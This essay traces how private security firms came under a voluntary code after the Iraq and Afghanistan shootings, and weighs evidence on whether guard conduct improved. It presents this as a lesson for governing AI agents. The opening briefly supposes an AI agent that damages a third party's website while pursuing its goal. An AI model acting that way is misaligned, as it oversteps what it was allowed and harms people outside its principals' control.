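# What voluntary codes for private security firms show about governing AI agents

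## How private security firms came under a voluntary code

Private security companies sell guarding, escort, surveillance and similar services. Some arm their staff and work in war zones. After shootings of civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan had damaged the industry's reputation, 58 firms voluntarily signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (the Code) in November 2010, and hundreds more followed. In 2013 governments, firms and campaign groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva, which certifies firms under the Code, monitors them and handles complaints.

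The Code is soft law, meaning rules such as codes, standards and public commitments that parties accept without a legal duty to obey. ICoCA is a multi-stakeholder initiative, in which governments, companies and civil society groups write and oversee rules together. Such arrangements tend to appear where a business works across many borders and no single state can police it.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts with limited human direction. It has little in common with an armed guard, but the two are in a similar position. Someone hires the guard or deploys the agent to do a job out of the hirer's sight, and judges the work mostly by whether the job got done. When the work goes wrong, it often harms someone outside the contract, such as a driver at a crossroads that a convoy wanted to clear, or the owner of a website that an agent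 damaged while pursuing its goal. That person did not choose the guard or the agent, cannot dismiss either, and may not know where to complain. The comparison is limited because a court can jail a guard but not an agent, and the guards' code was written on the assumption that criminal courts stood behind it.

### Iraq, Afghanistan and Order 17

In March 2011, more than 28,000 private security staff worked for the US Defense Department in Iraq and Afghanistan, about 18% of its contract workers there, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors* (2011). They guarded bases and building sites, rode with supply convoys and protected senior officials around the clock. In Afghanistan 95% of them were Afghans, while in Iraq most came from third countries and only 6% were Iraqis. Security contractors in Afghanistan were 2.75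 times as likely as soldiers to die in action. These numbers are rough, and the Defense Department began to collect them only in the second half of 2007, so it has no count for the first years of either war. They also exclude State Department guards, who were involved in several of the most notorious shootings.

The same report cites press accounts that convoy guards killed or wounded more than 30 civilians in a single Afghan district, Maywand, between 2006 and 2009. It also notes that American and Afghan officials complained in 2010 that guards on the Kandahar supply route regularly fired into villages as they passed. The Congressional Research Service said it had not tried to find out whether contractors abused people more often than soldiers did.

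Order Number 17 of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the US-led body that governed Iraq after the 2003 invasion, kept Iraqi courts from trying most of the foreign guards. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004) issued the final version on 27 June 2004, in the last days of its rule. The order made foreign contractors, but not Iraqi guards, immune from "Iraqi legal process" for anything they did under their contracts. It defined that phrase to include arrest, detention and proceedings in any Iraqi court, criminal or civil. The immunity expressly covered security work for embassies. If an Iraqi court had to decide whether a shooting fell within the contract, a certificate from the government that had sent the contractor settled the point. Only that government could waive the immunity, and only in writing.

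The Nation, in *Order 17*, repeated a Washington Post report that Lawrence Peter wrote the first draft. He later directed the Private Security Company Association of Iraq, which represented at least fifty firms.

Order 17 still allowed the guards' home countries to try them, so prosecution depended entirely on those countries' courts. For some guards, it was doubtful whether American criminal law applied. The US statute on crimes committed abroad covered Defense Department contractors and others who supported the military mission. Guards who protected diplomats worked for the State Department, and defence lawyers argued that the statute therefore did not apply to them, as Hananel reported for the Associated Press.

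The matter came to a head on 16 September 2007, when a team of guards from Blackwater, an American firm working for the State Department, drove a convoy into Nisour Square in Baghdad to clear a path for diplomats. The guards fired machine guns and grenade launchers at civilians, including women and children, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, puts the dead at 14 unarmed civilians. Other accounts give 17, including ICoCA's page *The Nisour Square Massacre*, which also records the guards' claim that insurgents had ambushed them. Order 17 ruled out a trial in Iraq. Four of the guards were convicted in the United States only in 2014, and the appeals went on for years.

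The immunity ended soon afterwards. Gibson Dunn (2008), a law firm, told its clients that a new agreement between the United States and Iraq would end it on 1 January 2009 and put all contractors under Iraqi criminal and civil law. The Swiss government started work that month on what became the Code.

### From a document for states to a code for firms

In 2005, the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought governments, firms and civil society groups together in the Swiss Initiative, according to MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt (2019) in *Certifying Private Security Companies*. Critics were saying that security contractors worked in a legal vacuum, and the Swiss wanted to show that the laws of war already covered them.

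In September 2008, seventeen states endorsed the result, the Montreux Document. Its first part restates states' existing duties under international law and sorts them by the state's relation to a firm: the state that hires it, the state where it works, and its home state. At Nisour Square, the United States was both the hiring state and the home state, and the firm was working in Iraq. The second part lists 73 good practices, such as licensing firms and writing conduct rules into contracts. Neither part creates new law. Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser (2016), in *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct*, note that not every state is expected to manage all the practices.

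The firms noticed that the Montreux Document is addressed to states. Andrew Clapham, a Geneva professor of international law who attended as an observer, told ICoCA's podcast that the governments sent the firms, academics and campaigners out of the room for the final session. Russia had raised a last-minute objection because it held that states should not use such companies at all. While the groups waited outside, one or two company men said that they would like a code of their own. One gave Clapham a commercial reason, saying "we want to keep the Cowboys out." A firm that signed a serious code could show the United Nations, a charity or an embassy that it was not another Blackwater. Clapham compared the code to the dolphin-friendly label on a tin of tuna.

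*Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (Buzatu, 2015) gives the fullest account of what came next. Anne-Marie Buzatu worked for the Geneva body that facilitated the talks, and she admits that this makes her less impartial. In the spring of 2009 the Swiss held separate workshops for firms, civil society and governments, then brought together nearly fifty people from all the groups at Nyon that June. Industry groups declared there that a code must comply with human rights law and include effective oversight. Two public drafts followed in 2010. Buzatu describes surprisingly little conflict between the groups, though the civil society workshop had raised an objection that the text never fully resolved. It warned that a voluntary code might make the firms that already behaved well look good and leave out the ones that most needed watching.

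Something like that sorting did occur early on. The Congressional Research Service counted 29 security firms working for the US Defense Department in Iraq and Afghanistan in the spring of 2011, of which 19 had signed the code. Six of the ten that had not signed were Afghan companies, and by then many of the guards causing trouble in Afghanistan were Afghans.

### Why the negotiators did not write a treaty

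In late 2008 the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries released a draft treaty. It would have required states to license private security firms, and it listed jobs that no firm should do, including combat, taking prisoners and interrogating detainees. It would also have made each state responsible for the firms registered or working in its jurisdiction.

Buzatu gives substantive and political reasons for the draft treaty's failure. A treaty binds only states, and the states where guards work are often the least able to enforce it. Only another state could bring a complaint to the committee the draft proposed, so an injured Iraqi would have needed a foreign government to act for him. In UN votes, developing countries supported the draft and Western governments opposed it, the United States and Britain most strongly. The industry disliked the draft because it came out of a mandate about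 mercenaries.

Politics seems to have decided that the firms would come under a voluntary code rather than binding law. Britain and the United States were home to more of these companies than anywhere else, and weak courts in Baghdad or Kabul were a poor reason not to license them at home. A treaty that those two governments refused to join would have missed most of the market. Still, even a willing home state's law may not be enforced. South Africa passed a strict law on military assistance abroad in 1998, when at least thousands of its citizens did such work. Buzatu counts fewer than ten convictions under it, all plea bargains that ended in fines.

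Clapham recalls that the drafters of the Code never seriously discussed a treaty, because the Montreux process was as close to a binding agreement as states would go. The firms did not need a treaty either, since their purpose was to help buyers tell firms apart. Clapham also describes how the voluntary Code could become binding through contracts. The drafters wrote it so that a client could attach it to a contract, with duties specific enough that a breach would be grounds for ending the deal. Earlier industry codes had only promised to uphold human rights in general, which is hard to enforce.

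Some campaigners worried that a working code would reduce the pressure on governments to legislate. Cockayne (2013), in *Private security's new accountability regime*, thought this possible in theory, but expected monitoring to produce evidence that advocates of binding law could use. UN talks continued, and in April 2025, nearly seventeen years after Montreux, ICoCA (2025) welcomed the revised fourth draft of a UN instrument on private military and security companies as a basis for negotiation.

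### What the Code asks of a firm

The Code has a part on how guards may treat people and a part on how the company must run itself.

The Code allows guards to use only force that is strictly necessary, proportionate to the threat and appropriate to the situation. Its firearms rule copies half a sentence from the UN's principles for police but omits the half about making arrests, because private guards should not have that power. Buzatu reads the result as the right any civilian has to defend themselves and others. The Code does not give guards a soldier's right to fight, and they get wider powers only if a state formally brings them into its law enforcement, in which case the rules for police apply.

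The Code allows a firm to guard, transport or question detainees only when a state has hired it to do so and its staff have been trained in the relevant law. It bans torture outright, although some participants argued that only states can violate the ban on torture. Clapham recalls that the firms found it absurd that a contractor might torture someone and still comply with the Code. The Code also bans human trafficking, forced and child labour, sexual exploitation and discrimination. Pay and union rights get much less attention, and Clapham suspects that the United States would have resisted a strong text on them.

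The company itself must vet recruits and subcontractors, train guards, control its weapons and report incidents. It must write the Code into its subcontracts, so that it cannot avoid its duties by passing the work on. It must also run a fair and accessible grievance procedure that lets staff and outsiders complain about breaches of the Code and offers an effective remedy. The company must investigate complaints promptly and impartially, discipline those at fault, and protect employees who report wrongdoing in good faith.

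All this applies only in what the Code calls "complex environments", which are places suffering or recovering from unrest or instability, where the rule of law has badly weakened and the state can do little or nothing about it. The first draft, from January 2010, covered security work everywhere, in war or peace. The second draft, that August, added the limit.

Accounts differ on why the Code applies only in some countries. Buzatu says that overseeing guards all over the world would cost too much, and that states able to regulate the firms themselves should do so. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, who also contributed to the drafting, describe fraught discussions in which civil society wanted a broad code, industry wanted a narrow one, and industry won. These accounts are compatible, because cost was a reasonable argument and the firms that would face inspections had every reason to press it.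 As a result, the Code's reach depends on the condition of the local government, not on what the guard does. The Code does not cover a guard who shoots a trespasser at a mine in a stable country, but it may cover one who does the same across the border. It was also unsettled who decides which countries count. Buzatu saw no clear progress on that in 2015, and four years later MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt reported that discussions were still going on.

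### Signatures first, oversight later

The Code called for an independent oversight body but did not create one. Its drafters chose to publish the standards first so that firms could start to adapt. In the meantime, a firm could sign by sending the Swiss government a letter with a short description of its business and a promise to comply. Firms paid no fee, and nobody checked them. Training and consulting companies that did no guarding also signed and were listed on the website. The list grew from 592 firms in February 2013 to 708 by the end of that year, though most of them never joined ICoCA.

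Cockayne tested whether firms that signed the Code followed it. A UN panel had alleged that several firms, at least one of them a signatory, were involved in deaths during training in Somalia, and possibly in attacks on civilians there. He wrote to the firms to ask what they were doing to let victims complain, as the Code required. Only one replied, and it denied everything and made clear that it would sue him if he pursued the matter.

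A steering committee of nine, three each from firms, governments and civil society, spent more than two years designing the oversight body, about twice as long as the Code had planned. Clapham says the hard part was deciding how intrusive the monitoring should be, and that parallel work at the Pentagon on an American standard slowed things down while firms waited to see which would prevail. The first draft of the charter ran to 26 pages and drew more than 800 comments. The second had 11 pages, largely because it left a future board to settle the detailed procedures for certifying firms, monitoring them and hearing complaints. In their *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, campaign groups had argued that the Code would be credible only if the charter did not put off key issues.

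The parties agreed on ICoCA's charter at Montreux in February 2013, and the association opened that September. At the launch, Betty King, the US ambassador to the UN in Geneva, promised that Washington would use its contracts to support it. Global Issues' *Watchdog Body Will Oversee Private Military Contractors* (2013) quotes her reason, which was that misconduct by firms the US did not supervise "can sour public perceptions" of all security firms. Company representatives had earlier made a similar point.

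ICoCA's members are divided into three pillars: governments, security firms and civil society organisations. A vote in the general assembly passes only if it carries in each pillar separately, so the firms cannot win by outnumbering the others. The board has twelve seats, four to a pillar. Its decisions need eight votes, with at least two from every pillar, so any three members of one pillar can block them. One of the government seats was empty at the end of October 2025, according to ICoCA (2025). The buyers of security have no pillar of their own. The drafters debated adding one, a fourth leg to the stool in Clapham's phrase, but oil companies, aid agencies and similar buyers mostly preferred to wait and see, and governments, which also buy security, already had a pillar.

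Under its charter, ICoCA certifies firms, monitors them and handles complaints. It certifies a firm when it judges that the firm's policies and systems meet the Code, and it relies heavily on certificates that commercial auditors issue under separate standards. To monitor firms, it collects their reports and information from elsewhere, and sends reviewers into the field where there is cause. If the board finds a breach, it works out a correction with the firm, and it can suspend a firm that refuses to cooperate. Anyone can file a complaint alleging a breach of the Code, including a person who says that the firm's own grievance mechanism is unfair or out of reach. ICoCA can refer such a person elsewhere or offer to mediate. The steering committee also considered letting ICoCA arbitrate, with decisions binding on those who took part, but dropped the idea as too expensive, too complicated and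 likely to get in the way of local investigations.

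## Three views of what the code achieved

By the end of 2013, private security firms had a code to follow, an association to oversee them and commercial auditors to certify them. Scholars disagree about how much this helped the people guards might harm. Some think it made guards behave better, while others think it improved little except the industry's reputation. A third group, mostly lawyers, thinks the rules have force only where a government or another client makes them a condition of doing business. Most of these writers had little data on what guards did, so many of their claims are predictions that later evidence could confirm or refute.

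### A web of soft rules

The political scientist Deborah Avant, in *Governance Shifts in Security*, makes the fullest case that the arrangement worked. She begins with governments' long effort to outlaw mercenaries. African states, which had seen the most of them during the Cold War, pressed for a treaty in the 1980s, and the UN adopted one in 1989. By the time it took effect, the market had changed. Firms were openly selling guarding and training to governments, oil companies and charities, and it was doubtful whether the ban applied to them. The three largest exporters of these services, the United States, Britain and South Africa, did not support it.

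Avant calls what came next "complex governance", meaning that governments, markets, and networks of companies and campaigners share the work of making and enforcing rules. The Montreux Document set out the duties of states, and the Code then did the same for firms. An American standard called PSC.1, which later became the international standard ISO 18788, turned the Code into requirements that an auditor could check and a client could put in a contract. Both are management system standards, which prescribe a firm's policies and procedures rather than results. Some governments then wrote the standards into their purchasing rules. A firm that cares little what campaigners think may still care about its contract with an embassy. It has more reason to comply when American rules, British rules and the demands of oil companies agree.

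In Avant's judgement this system "tamed what looked like a downward cycle of behavior", though it did not stop the industry growing. Much of her argument rests on the United States, which had opposed international coordination because it wanted to act as it chose. In 2009 Congress told a Pentagon office to find a standard for deciding which firms could bid for its contracts. Officials there, who had been tracking incidents in Iraq, saw that firms on American government contracts were only a small fraction of the private security in the country. The other firms could upset American policy just as badly. The officials therefore wanted a standard that applied whoever the client was, rather than a purely American one, and the Pentagon backed the Code.

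Avant uses this episode to answer the objection that soft rules work only because a powerful state backs them. She accepts that American support mattered a great deal. But the talks came first, and they changed what American officials thought was in their interest.

Anne-Marie Buzatu's insider account of largely smooth negotiations supports Avant's expectation that people who help write a rule will be more willing to follow it. But Buzatu's evidence is about the negotiators, few of whom had ever been responsible for how a guard behaved at a checkpoint.

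Avant compares private security with small arms to show that the choice of method mattered. Both markets grew when the Cold War ended, as shrinking armies released soldiers who could sell their services and surplus weapons reached the black market. The number of arms manufacturers tripled between 1980 and 2000. With small arms, though, each camp already knew what it wanted. Campaign groups formed a coalition in 1999 to win a binding treaty like the recent ban on landmines, while the National Rifle Association and its allies abroad wanted no international rules at all.

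At a UN conference on small arms in 2001, the United States took a position close to the gun lobby's, and states agreed only on a non-binding Programme of Action, which Human Rights Watch mocked as the "Program of Inaction". A review conference in 2006 failed to extend it. States adopted a binding Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, but compromises left its rules on importing, transporting and brokering small arms weaker than the programme's. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

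In 2000 the gun maker Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to make its guns harder for children to fire and to have its dealers run background checks, even at gun shows. Gun-control campaigners distrusted the deal because it fell short of law. The National Rifle Association organised a boycott, and the company's sales fell sharply. Avant wonders whether accepting the deal might have brought the gun industry into the talks, as the Swiss had brought in the security firms. She concludes that "good enough" governance is probably the best available and that holding out for a treaty can leave a problem with no governance at all.

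The comparison is better evidence of how to get an agreement than of what an agreement does. It also has a weakness as an experiment, because the two industries wanted different things before anyone chose a way of negotiating. Security firms wanted to stop being called mercenaries, and their biggest clients had been embarrassed in public. Gun makers had customers who detested regulation and a lobby ready to punish any company that gave way. The Swiss method may therefore not be the only reason the security firms reached an agreement.

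Avant counts governance as effective when it brings in the relevant parties and their efforts reinforce one another, so the Code could pass her test even if no guard behaved differently. She gives no count of shootings before and after the Code, and she describes her evaluation of the two cases as cursory.

Avant acknowledges other weak points. Some American offices did not know they had a role in the system, and in 2015 a State Department office changed its rules in a way that threatened American compliance with the Montreux Document. Experts had settled these matters quietly, so few politicians felt committed to them. Avant was unsure whether ICoCA would keep succeeding, but she hoped that a system with no single centre could survive the loss of one important member, because oil and mining companies might keep asking for the same standards after a government had stopped.

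If she is right, incident records should show that guards behaved better from about 2010, including on non-American contracts. The improvement should also have outlasted the wars that prompted it.

### Legitimacy without accountability

The critics accept most of this history but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the Code improved the firms' bad reputation without guaranteeing that guards would change their behavior. Avant herself reports this charge, using the phrase "regulatory façade".

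In *Private Military and Security Companies*, Raymond Saner made a version of this argument about the commercial standards rather than the Code. He argued that leading firms, under growing criticism, had promoted their own standards to avoid stricter rules, and that this could create a grey area in which a firm answered to an industry standard rather than directly to humanitarian law. Saner saw these standards as a rival to the Montreux Document and the Code, whereas Avant sees them all as layers that support each other. Avant has a good reply, since PSC.1 refers explicitly to both the Montreux Document and the Code. But Saner also found that only 18 of the fifty largest military and security firms he could identify had signed the Code. Many of the fifty do other work besides security, which may partly explain why so few had signed.

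Critics suspect what sociologists call decoupling, in which a firm adopts the required paperwork but its conduct does not follow. This can happen without anyone lying. Head office hires a compliance manager, writes a policy on the use of force and passes an audit, while the guards on the road, who may work for a subcontractor, carry on as before because their supervisor still judges them by whether the convoy arrived. Decoupling is most likely where outsiders can inspect documents but not behaviour, and where a firm can earn the reward with documents alone. Private security in a war zone closely fits both conditions. Most of Cockayne's letters about victims' complaints went unanswered, which is an early hint of decoupling.

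Defenders of codes can reply that insincere adoption is a normal stage on the way to something better. In the usual theory of how international norms spread, a few advocates first persuade others that a rule is right. Then states or firms adopt it in numbers, many of them only because they do not want to stand out. In the last stage, which scholars call internalisation, people follow the rule out of habit, without weighing the pros and cons. Even insincere adoption helps this happen, because a firm that has signed gives its critics a text to quote against it and employs trainers and lawyers whose jobs depend on taking the text seriously. After some years, new recruits have never worked any other way. On this theory, the rush of signatures up to 2013 was the middle stage, and it would be a mistake to judge the Code by it.

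The critics answer that norms can also regress, and their best example comes from the same industry. The norm against hiring mercenaries took hold in the nineteenth century and was backed by a treaty by 1989. UN experts treated the new security firms as mercenaries for more than a decade, but around 2008 they began to treat them as companies in need of regulation. Avant counts that as progress towards agreement, but anyone who held the older norm could call it a retreat.

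More recently, Russia's Wagner Group has fought in several wars with little sign that any state holds it to account. As the legal scholar Asaf Lubin (2025) notes on ICoCA's blog, President Trump pardoned the Blackwater guards convicted over Nisour Square at the end of his first term. These examples show that the states whose support gives the Code much of its influence can change their minds. They don't show that firms under the Code began to behave worse, because Wagner was never among them and the pardon was a president's act.

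If the critics are right, we would expect certificates to multiply without any clear link to how guards behave, grievance mechanisms to exist in company manuals but go mostly unused, and standards to slip once the press and big clients lose interest.

### The case for a treaty, and where the talks stand

The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries concluded that states needed binding law. It set out its reasons in a 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council, along with a draft convention. One of its members, Anton Katz, later repeated the argument in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. He said that national laws did not adequately cover the registration and licensing of firms and gave victims no effective remedy, and that both problems were worse because firms often worked across borders. He added that a convention would complement the existing rules.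 Transparency Deutschland's *Private Military and Security Companies* (2016) took a similar view of national law, reporting that many firms and their staff are never punished for crimes they commit abroad.

A code for companies could hardly have included the draft treaty's list of forbidden jobs, because the firms that signed it were unlikely to agree to a ban on their best-paid work. As Lubin observes, the Code assumes that states will go on outsourcing security and tries to limit the damage.

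The group's text went before governments in May 2011 as the UN Human Rights Council's *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011). The Council's mandate to the states considering it expressly included the option of a legally binding instrument. They were still deliberating in December 2016. In 2017 the Council asked a new group of states to work out the content of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", a phrase repeated in the report on the group's third session (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). This meant the states agreed to draft the rules before deciding whether they would be binding. The Council renewed the mandate in 2020 and again in 2023.

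At least one important provision has narrowed as the drafts have been revised. Lubin notes that the revised fourth draft, which states discussed in April 2025, would prohibit governments from contracting out combat, detention and interrogation. Earlier versions had also covered intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, criticised the fifth draft's provisions on weapons. States considered a revised version of that draft at the group's seventh session, from 27 to 30 April 2026. In *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, Privacy International objects that even this text largely leaves out surveillance, which has become a core part of what the firms sell.

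At that session some governments complained that parts of the text conflicted with their own laws or with treaties they had already joined. Others thought it would burden firms working lawfully. DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) reports these objections. DCAF is the Geneva centre that facilitated the talks on the Code, so its judgement carries some weight. It credits the Montreux Document and the Code with setting international standards, but finds that victims still face serious barriers to justice and that court cases against firms remain "all too rare". It wants the new instrument to make clear when a country's courts can try a foreigner for international crimes committed abroad.

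Nearly sixteen years after the Council first took up the question, the states have a draft but have not agreed on whether it will be binding. Avant could take this as proof that waiting for a treaty means going without rules. The critics could point out that the governments that most favored soft law also voted against a treaty, so the failure to agree on one is weak evidence of whether it would have worked.

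### Rules that need a state or a client behind them

Daphné Richemond-Barak (2014), in *Can Self-Regulation Work?*, thinks both sides misdescribe the Code when they call it self-regulation. She places it between purely voluntary rules and rules that a government enforces, and prefers the term "co-regulation" because states convened the talks, promoted the result and helped oversee it. She judged the industry's schemes on transparency, participation and accountability. She saw real progress on the first two and said the sceptics should admit it. One of those sceptics, Renée de Nevers, had written in 2009 that the industry "does not lend itself to obligatory self-regulation".

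Richemond-Barak found accountability much weaker. Firms faced almost no penalty except suspension or expulsion, and an early draft of ICoCA's charter would have let an expelled firm apply again after two years. Individual guards faced no penalty under these schemes. She proposed that national bodies should do the monitoring and an international body should punish both firms and individual contractors. Eleven years later, Lubin still described expulsion as ICoCA's core sanction. Richemond-Barak's article is limited as evidence because whether expulsion hurts a firm depends mostly on the market, and she studied how the schemes were built and expressly left market conditions aside.

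Sorcha MacLeod, who co-wrote *Certifying Private Security Companies*, calls the arrangement "self-regulation plus", where the "plus" is the role of governments and campaign groups. Like Richemond-Barak's term, it emphasizes the people outside the industry who can make a firm comply.

Cedric Ryngaert, a Dutch professor of international law whom Lubin quotes, explains how a state can do this without passing a statute. He described the Code as an experiment in "the re-entry of the state" into an area of "stateless law". The state had stepped back when it handed guarding to private firms, and it could return as their customer. ICoCA cannot compel a firm to produce documents, but it can expel the firm. Expulsion matters little if no client cares. If a government accepts bids only from ICoCA members, however, an expelled firm can no longer win that government's contracts, so firms have a reason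 to answer ICoCA's questions. The US State Department and the Swiss government have adopted such rules. Elke Krahmann points out that the Montreux Document had already given hiring states 23 recommendations on how to select, contract and monitor firms.

Avant also gives contracts a large role, so she and Ryngaert differ partly in emphasis. She thinks the parts of the system support each other, and that it could survive losing the American government as a client. Ryngaert's argument implies that very little would be left without a demanding client. ICoCA does not claim to replace the state. Its *General statement at third session of the intergovernmental working group* (2022) put responsibility for prosecuting and punishing abuses "first and foremost" on states.

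Relying on the buyer is a problem because the buyer wants the job done. A client such as the State Department, which employed Blackwater at the time of Nisour Square, may be slow to look for faults in the firm that protects its people. Clients that don't ask for a certificate, including many local businesses, would have no effect on conduct. If this view is right, conduct should be better under clients that both require the rules and check that firms follow them, and should change little elsewhere, even within the same firm.

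### Where the three views part

The first disagreement is over whether guards behaved better at all. Shootings would have to fall faster than the amount of guard work to show an improvement, because there were fewer convoys to guard as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. The baseline is also uncertain because the early head counts of guards are so incomplete.

If conduct did improve, the cause is still disputed, but the timing would help identify it. Foreign contractors lost their immunity in Iraq nearly two years before the first firms signed the Code, and ICoCA opened almost three years after the signing. An improvement before the signing would be hard to credit to the Code, although the negotiations might have had some influence. A later improvement would call for comparing guards whose clients demanded compliance with guards whose clients did not. Avant expects the benefit to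 have spread to both groups, whereas Ryngaert's argument implies that it stayed mostly with the first.

The three views differ on what a certificate shows. Avant's view holds only if certified firms are safer than similar firms without a certificate. The critics expect auditors to have checked only that policies exist, which a firm can achieve without changing how its guards behave. Those who stress the buyer's role see a certificate mainly as a way to qualify to bid, and think its value depends on the client's willingness to act when something goes wrong.

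Complaints are the hardest evidence to interpret. Avant sees it as a sign of a well-governed industry when fewer complaints about a firm reach campaign groups. The critics would say that a low number may mean only that a shopkeeper in Maywand has never heard of ICoCA. Those who look to states and clients would ask whether the complaint ever reached a court or an official who could cancel the contract. People hurt by guards have no pillar of their own among ICoCA's three, so they must rely on campaign groups to speak for them.

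## Did contractors behave better afterwards?

American officials compiled most of the records of how private guards behaved in Iraq. Blackwater's incident reports cover January 2005 to September 2007, and a military database starts in February 2008. By July 2011, with US troops about to leave, nobody had settled who would keep collecting reports. The first firms had signed the Code only eight months earlier, so the best evidence comes from the years before the Code.

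### Blackwater's shooting reports

*Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), by the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, draws on 437 internal Blackwater incident reports. It was published two weeks after the Nisour Square shooting but does not cover it. From January 2005 to 12 September 2007, Blackwater guards fired their weapons in 195 incidents, about 1.4 a week. Their contract allowed only defensive force, but they fired first in 163 of the 195. They usually fired from a moving vehicle and drove on without checking whether they had hit anyone, so the 16 Iraqi casualties in the reports are a minimum.

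The committee also had reports from DynCorp and Triple Canopy, the other two firms that guarded American diplomats. This is how the three compared between January 2005 and April 2007, with the areas that the State Department gave each firm under its 2006 contract:

| Firm | Shooting incidents | Guards fired first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwater | 168 | 143 (85%) | Baghdad, Al-Hillah |
| DynCorp | 102 | 63 (62%) | Kirkuk, Erbil |
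| Triple Canopy | 36 | 30 (83%) | Basra, Tallil |

Blackwater had more shootings than the other two firms together. But it worked in Baghdad, and more than half of the serious contractor incidents the military later recorded happened in and around that city. When Triple Canopy's guards shot, they fired first almost as often as Blackwater's.

The yearly figures show no clear trend before Nisour Square. Blackwater reported 77 shootings in 2005, 61 in 2006, and 57 in the first eight and a half months of 2007, or about 82 a year. The share of shootings in which its guards fired first fell from 92% in 2005 to 68% in 2007. The company was also growing. Its 2004 contract allowed 482 staff in Iraq, and its 2006 contract allowed 1,020.

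All of this rests on the firm's own accounts, some of which were false, and nobody knows how many shootings went unreported. In June 2005, Blackwater guards in Al-Hillah killed a father of six who, according to his brothers, had only been standing at the side of the street. According to an internal State Department document, the men who fired failed to report the shooting at first and tried to cover it up. That November, a Blackwater motorcade hit 18 vehicles on a single round trip to the Oil Ministry. The company judged the team's written statements to be "invalid, inaccurate, and at best, dishonest reporting".

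### Why the number of missions matters

A count of shootings shows little about conduct without a count of missions. For example, if guards fired their weapons in 100 incidents one year and 50 the next, while missions fell from 10,000 to 4,000, the rate would have risen from 10 to 12.5 shootings per 1,000 missions. The total would have fallen only because there were fewer missions. For the rate to improve, shootings would have had to fall below 40.

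This objection applies to most claims that contractors improved, because the amount of guard work in Iraq changed from year to year and few official reports count it. A firm's total can also rise just because it won more work.

Two mission counts from before the reforms are public for the State Department's guards. *State Dept. Tallies 56 Shootings Involving Blackwater on Diplomatic Guard Duty* (CorpWatch, 2007) is a reposted newspaper story based on figures the department had just released. Blackwater had fired weapons 56 times on 1,873 convoy runs so far in 2007, about 30 times per 1,000 runs. DynCorp had reported 10 cases on about 1,500 runs in 2006, about 7 per 1,000.

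The DynCorp figure is hard to reconcile with the House committee's. If DynCorp had only 10 shootings in 2006, the other 92 that the committee counted must have happened in the remaining sixteen months of its period. It seems more likely that the committee and the State Department counted different things. The gap between the two firms may be real, but the figures are weak evidence of its size.

### The fall in 2008

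A former embassy security officer described the years before Nisour Square as the "Wild West". Convoys sped through crowded streets, sometimes on the wrong side of the road, and guards threw water bottles and fruit at civilians or fired shots to warn them off. Within months of the massacre, the State Department and the military changed how they supervised guards. The department put its own agents in convoys, fitted cameras to vehicles and created a team to investigate every weapons discharge. In February 2008 it told guards to fire only aimed shots and to make every effort to avoid civilian casualties. The military set up offices to track contractors' convoys and required firms to report serious incidents within four hours.

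Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed these changes in the first half of 2008. GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2008) credits both departments with stronger oversight, but GAO did not assess how well the procedures worked, because they were too new.

The steepest drop in any of the records is in the embassy's own figures, reported in the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Secretary of State's Panel on Personal Protective Services* (2008). The embassy counted between 4 and 12 incidents in which contractors used deadly force in each month of 2007, and one in total in the first ten months of 2008.

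Fewer missions cannot plausibly explain a fall that large. At Blackwater's 2007 rate, guards would have fired about once every 33 convoy runs, and they certainly made far more than 33 runs in ten months. The inspectors found the embassy's agents so busy that some were making back-to-back trips.

Differing definitions may explain part of the drop. Besides the one deadly force incident, the embassy's investigators had looked into 13 cases since January 2008 in which contractors discharged firearms. The inspectors did not explain how the two numbers relate. The 13 may include cases involving contractors who escorted aid staff and other contractors rather than diplomats. But at Blackwater's old rate, 13 shootings would have occurred in only about 435 runs. The comparison is rough because that rate comes from one firm, but it leaves a large margin for error.

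The guards also faced much less danger, and guards who meet fewer threats will shoot less even if they are no more careful. Iraq averaged 180 attacks a day in December 2007, according to *Daily attacks in Iraq drop nearly 95 percent* (Kruzel, 2008). A year later the weekly average was 10 a day. Embassy officials told the inspectors that better security was the main reason for the fall in the use of deadly force.

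The timing only partly fits that explanation. There were still 180 attacks a day at the end of 2007, but the embassy's count of deadly force was at or near zero from January 2008. Attacks may already have been falling by then, which would help the officials' case. However, Blackwater's guards had fired first in more than four out of five of their earlier shootings, so they could have shot much less often even while the war went on.

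### The military's database

The Defense Department employed about 10,000 guards and the State Department 1,400, by GAO's count in 2008. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), a watchdog that reported to Congress, audited the military's records of the Defense Department's guards. SIGIR's *Opportunities to Improve Processes for Reporting, Investigating, and Remediating Serious Incidents* (2009) contains a rare count of missions. Between February 2008 and February 2009 the military recorded 784 serious incidents and 91,481 missions, or fewer than 9 incidents per 1,000.

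That rate is a poor measure of how guards behaved, because the military's definition of a serious incident covered almost anything that went wrong. The 784 incidents include 105 bombs aimed at convoys, 171 traffic accidents, suicides and deaths from natural causes. In 93 cases guards used what the military called a graduated force response, warning off a person or vehicle and shooting only if the warnings failed. Another 56 were accidental shots. The total also includes incidents at fixed posts, where guards go on no missions.

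Some trends within the year were encouraging. Graduated force responses and small-arms fire generally declined, and traffic accidents became the most common type of incident. But the database can't be used for a comparison with 2007, because the military started it after the reforms. It also leaves out the convoys that carried diplomats, which the embassy tracked separately.

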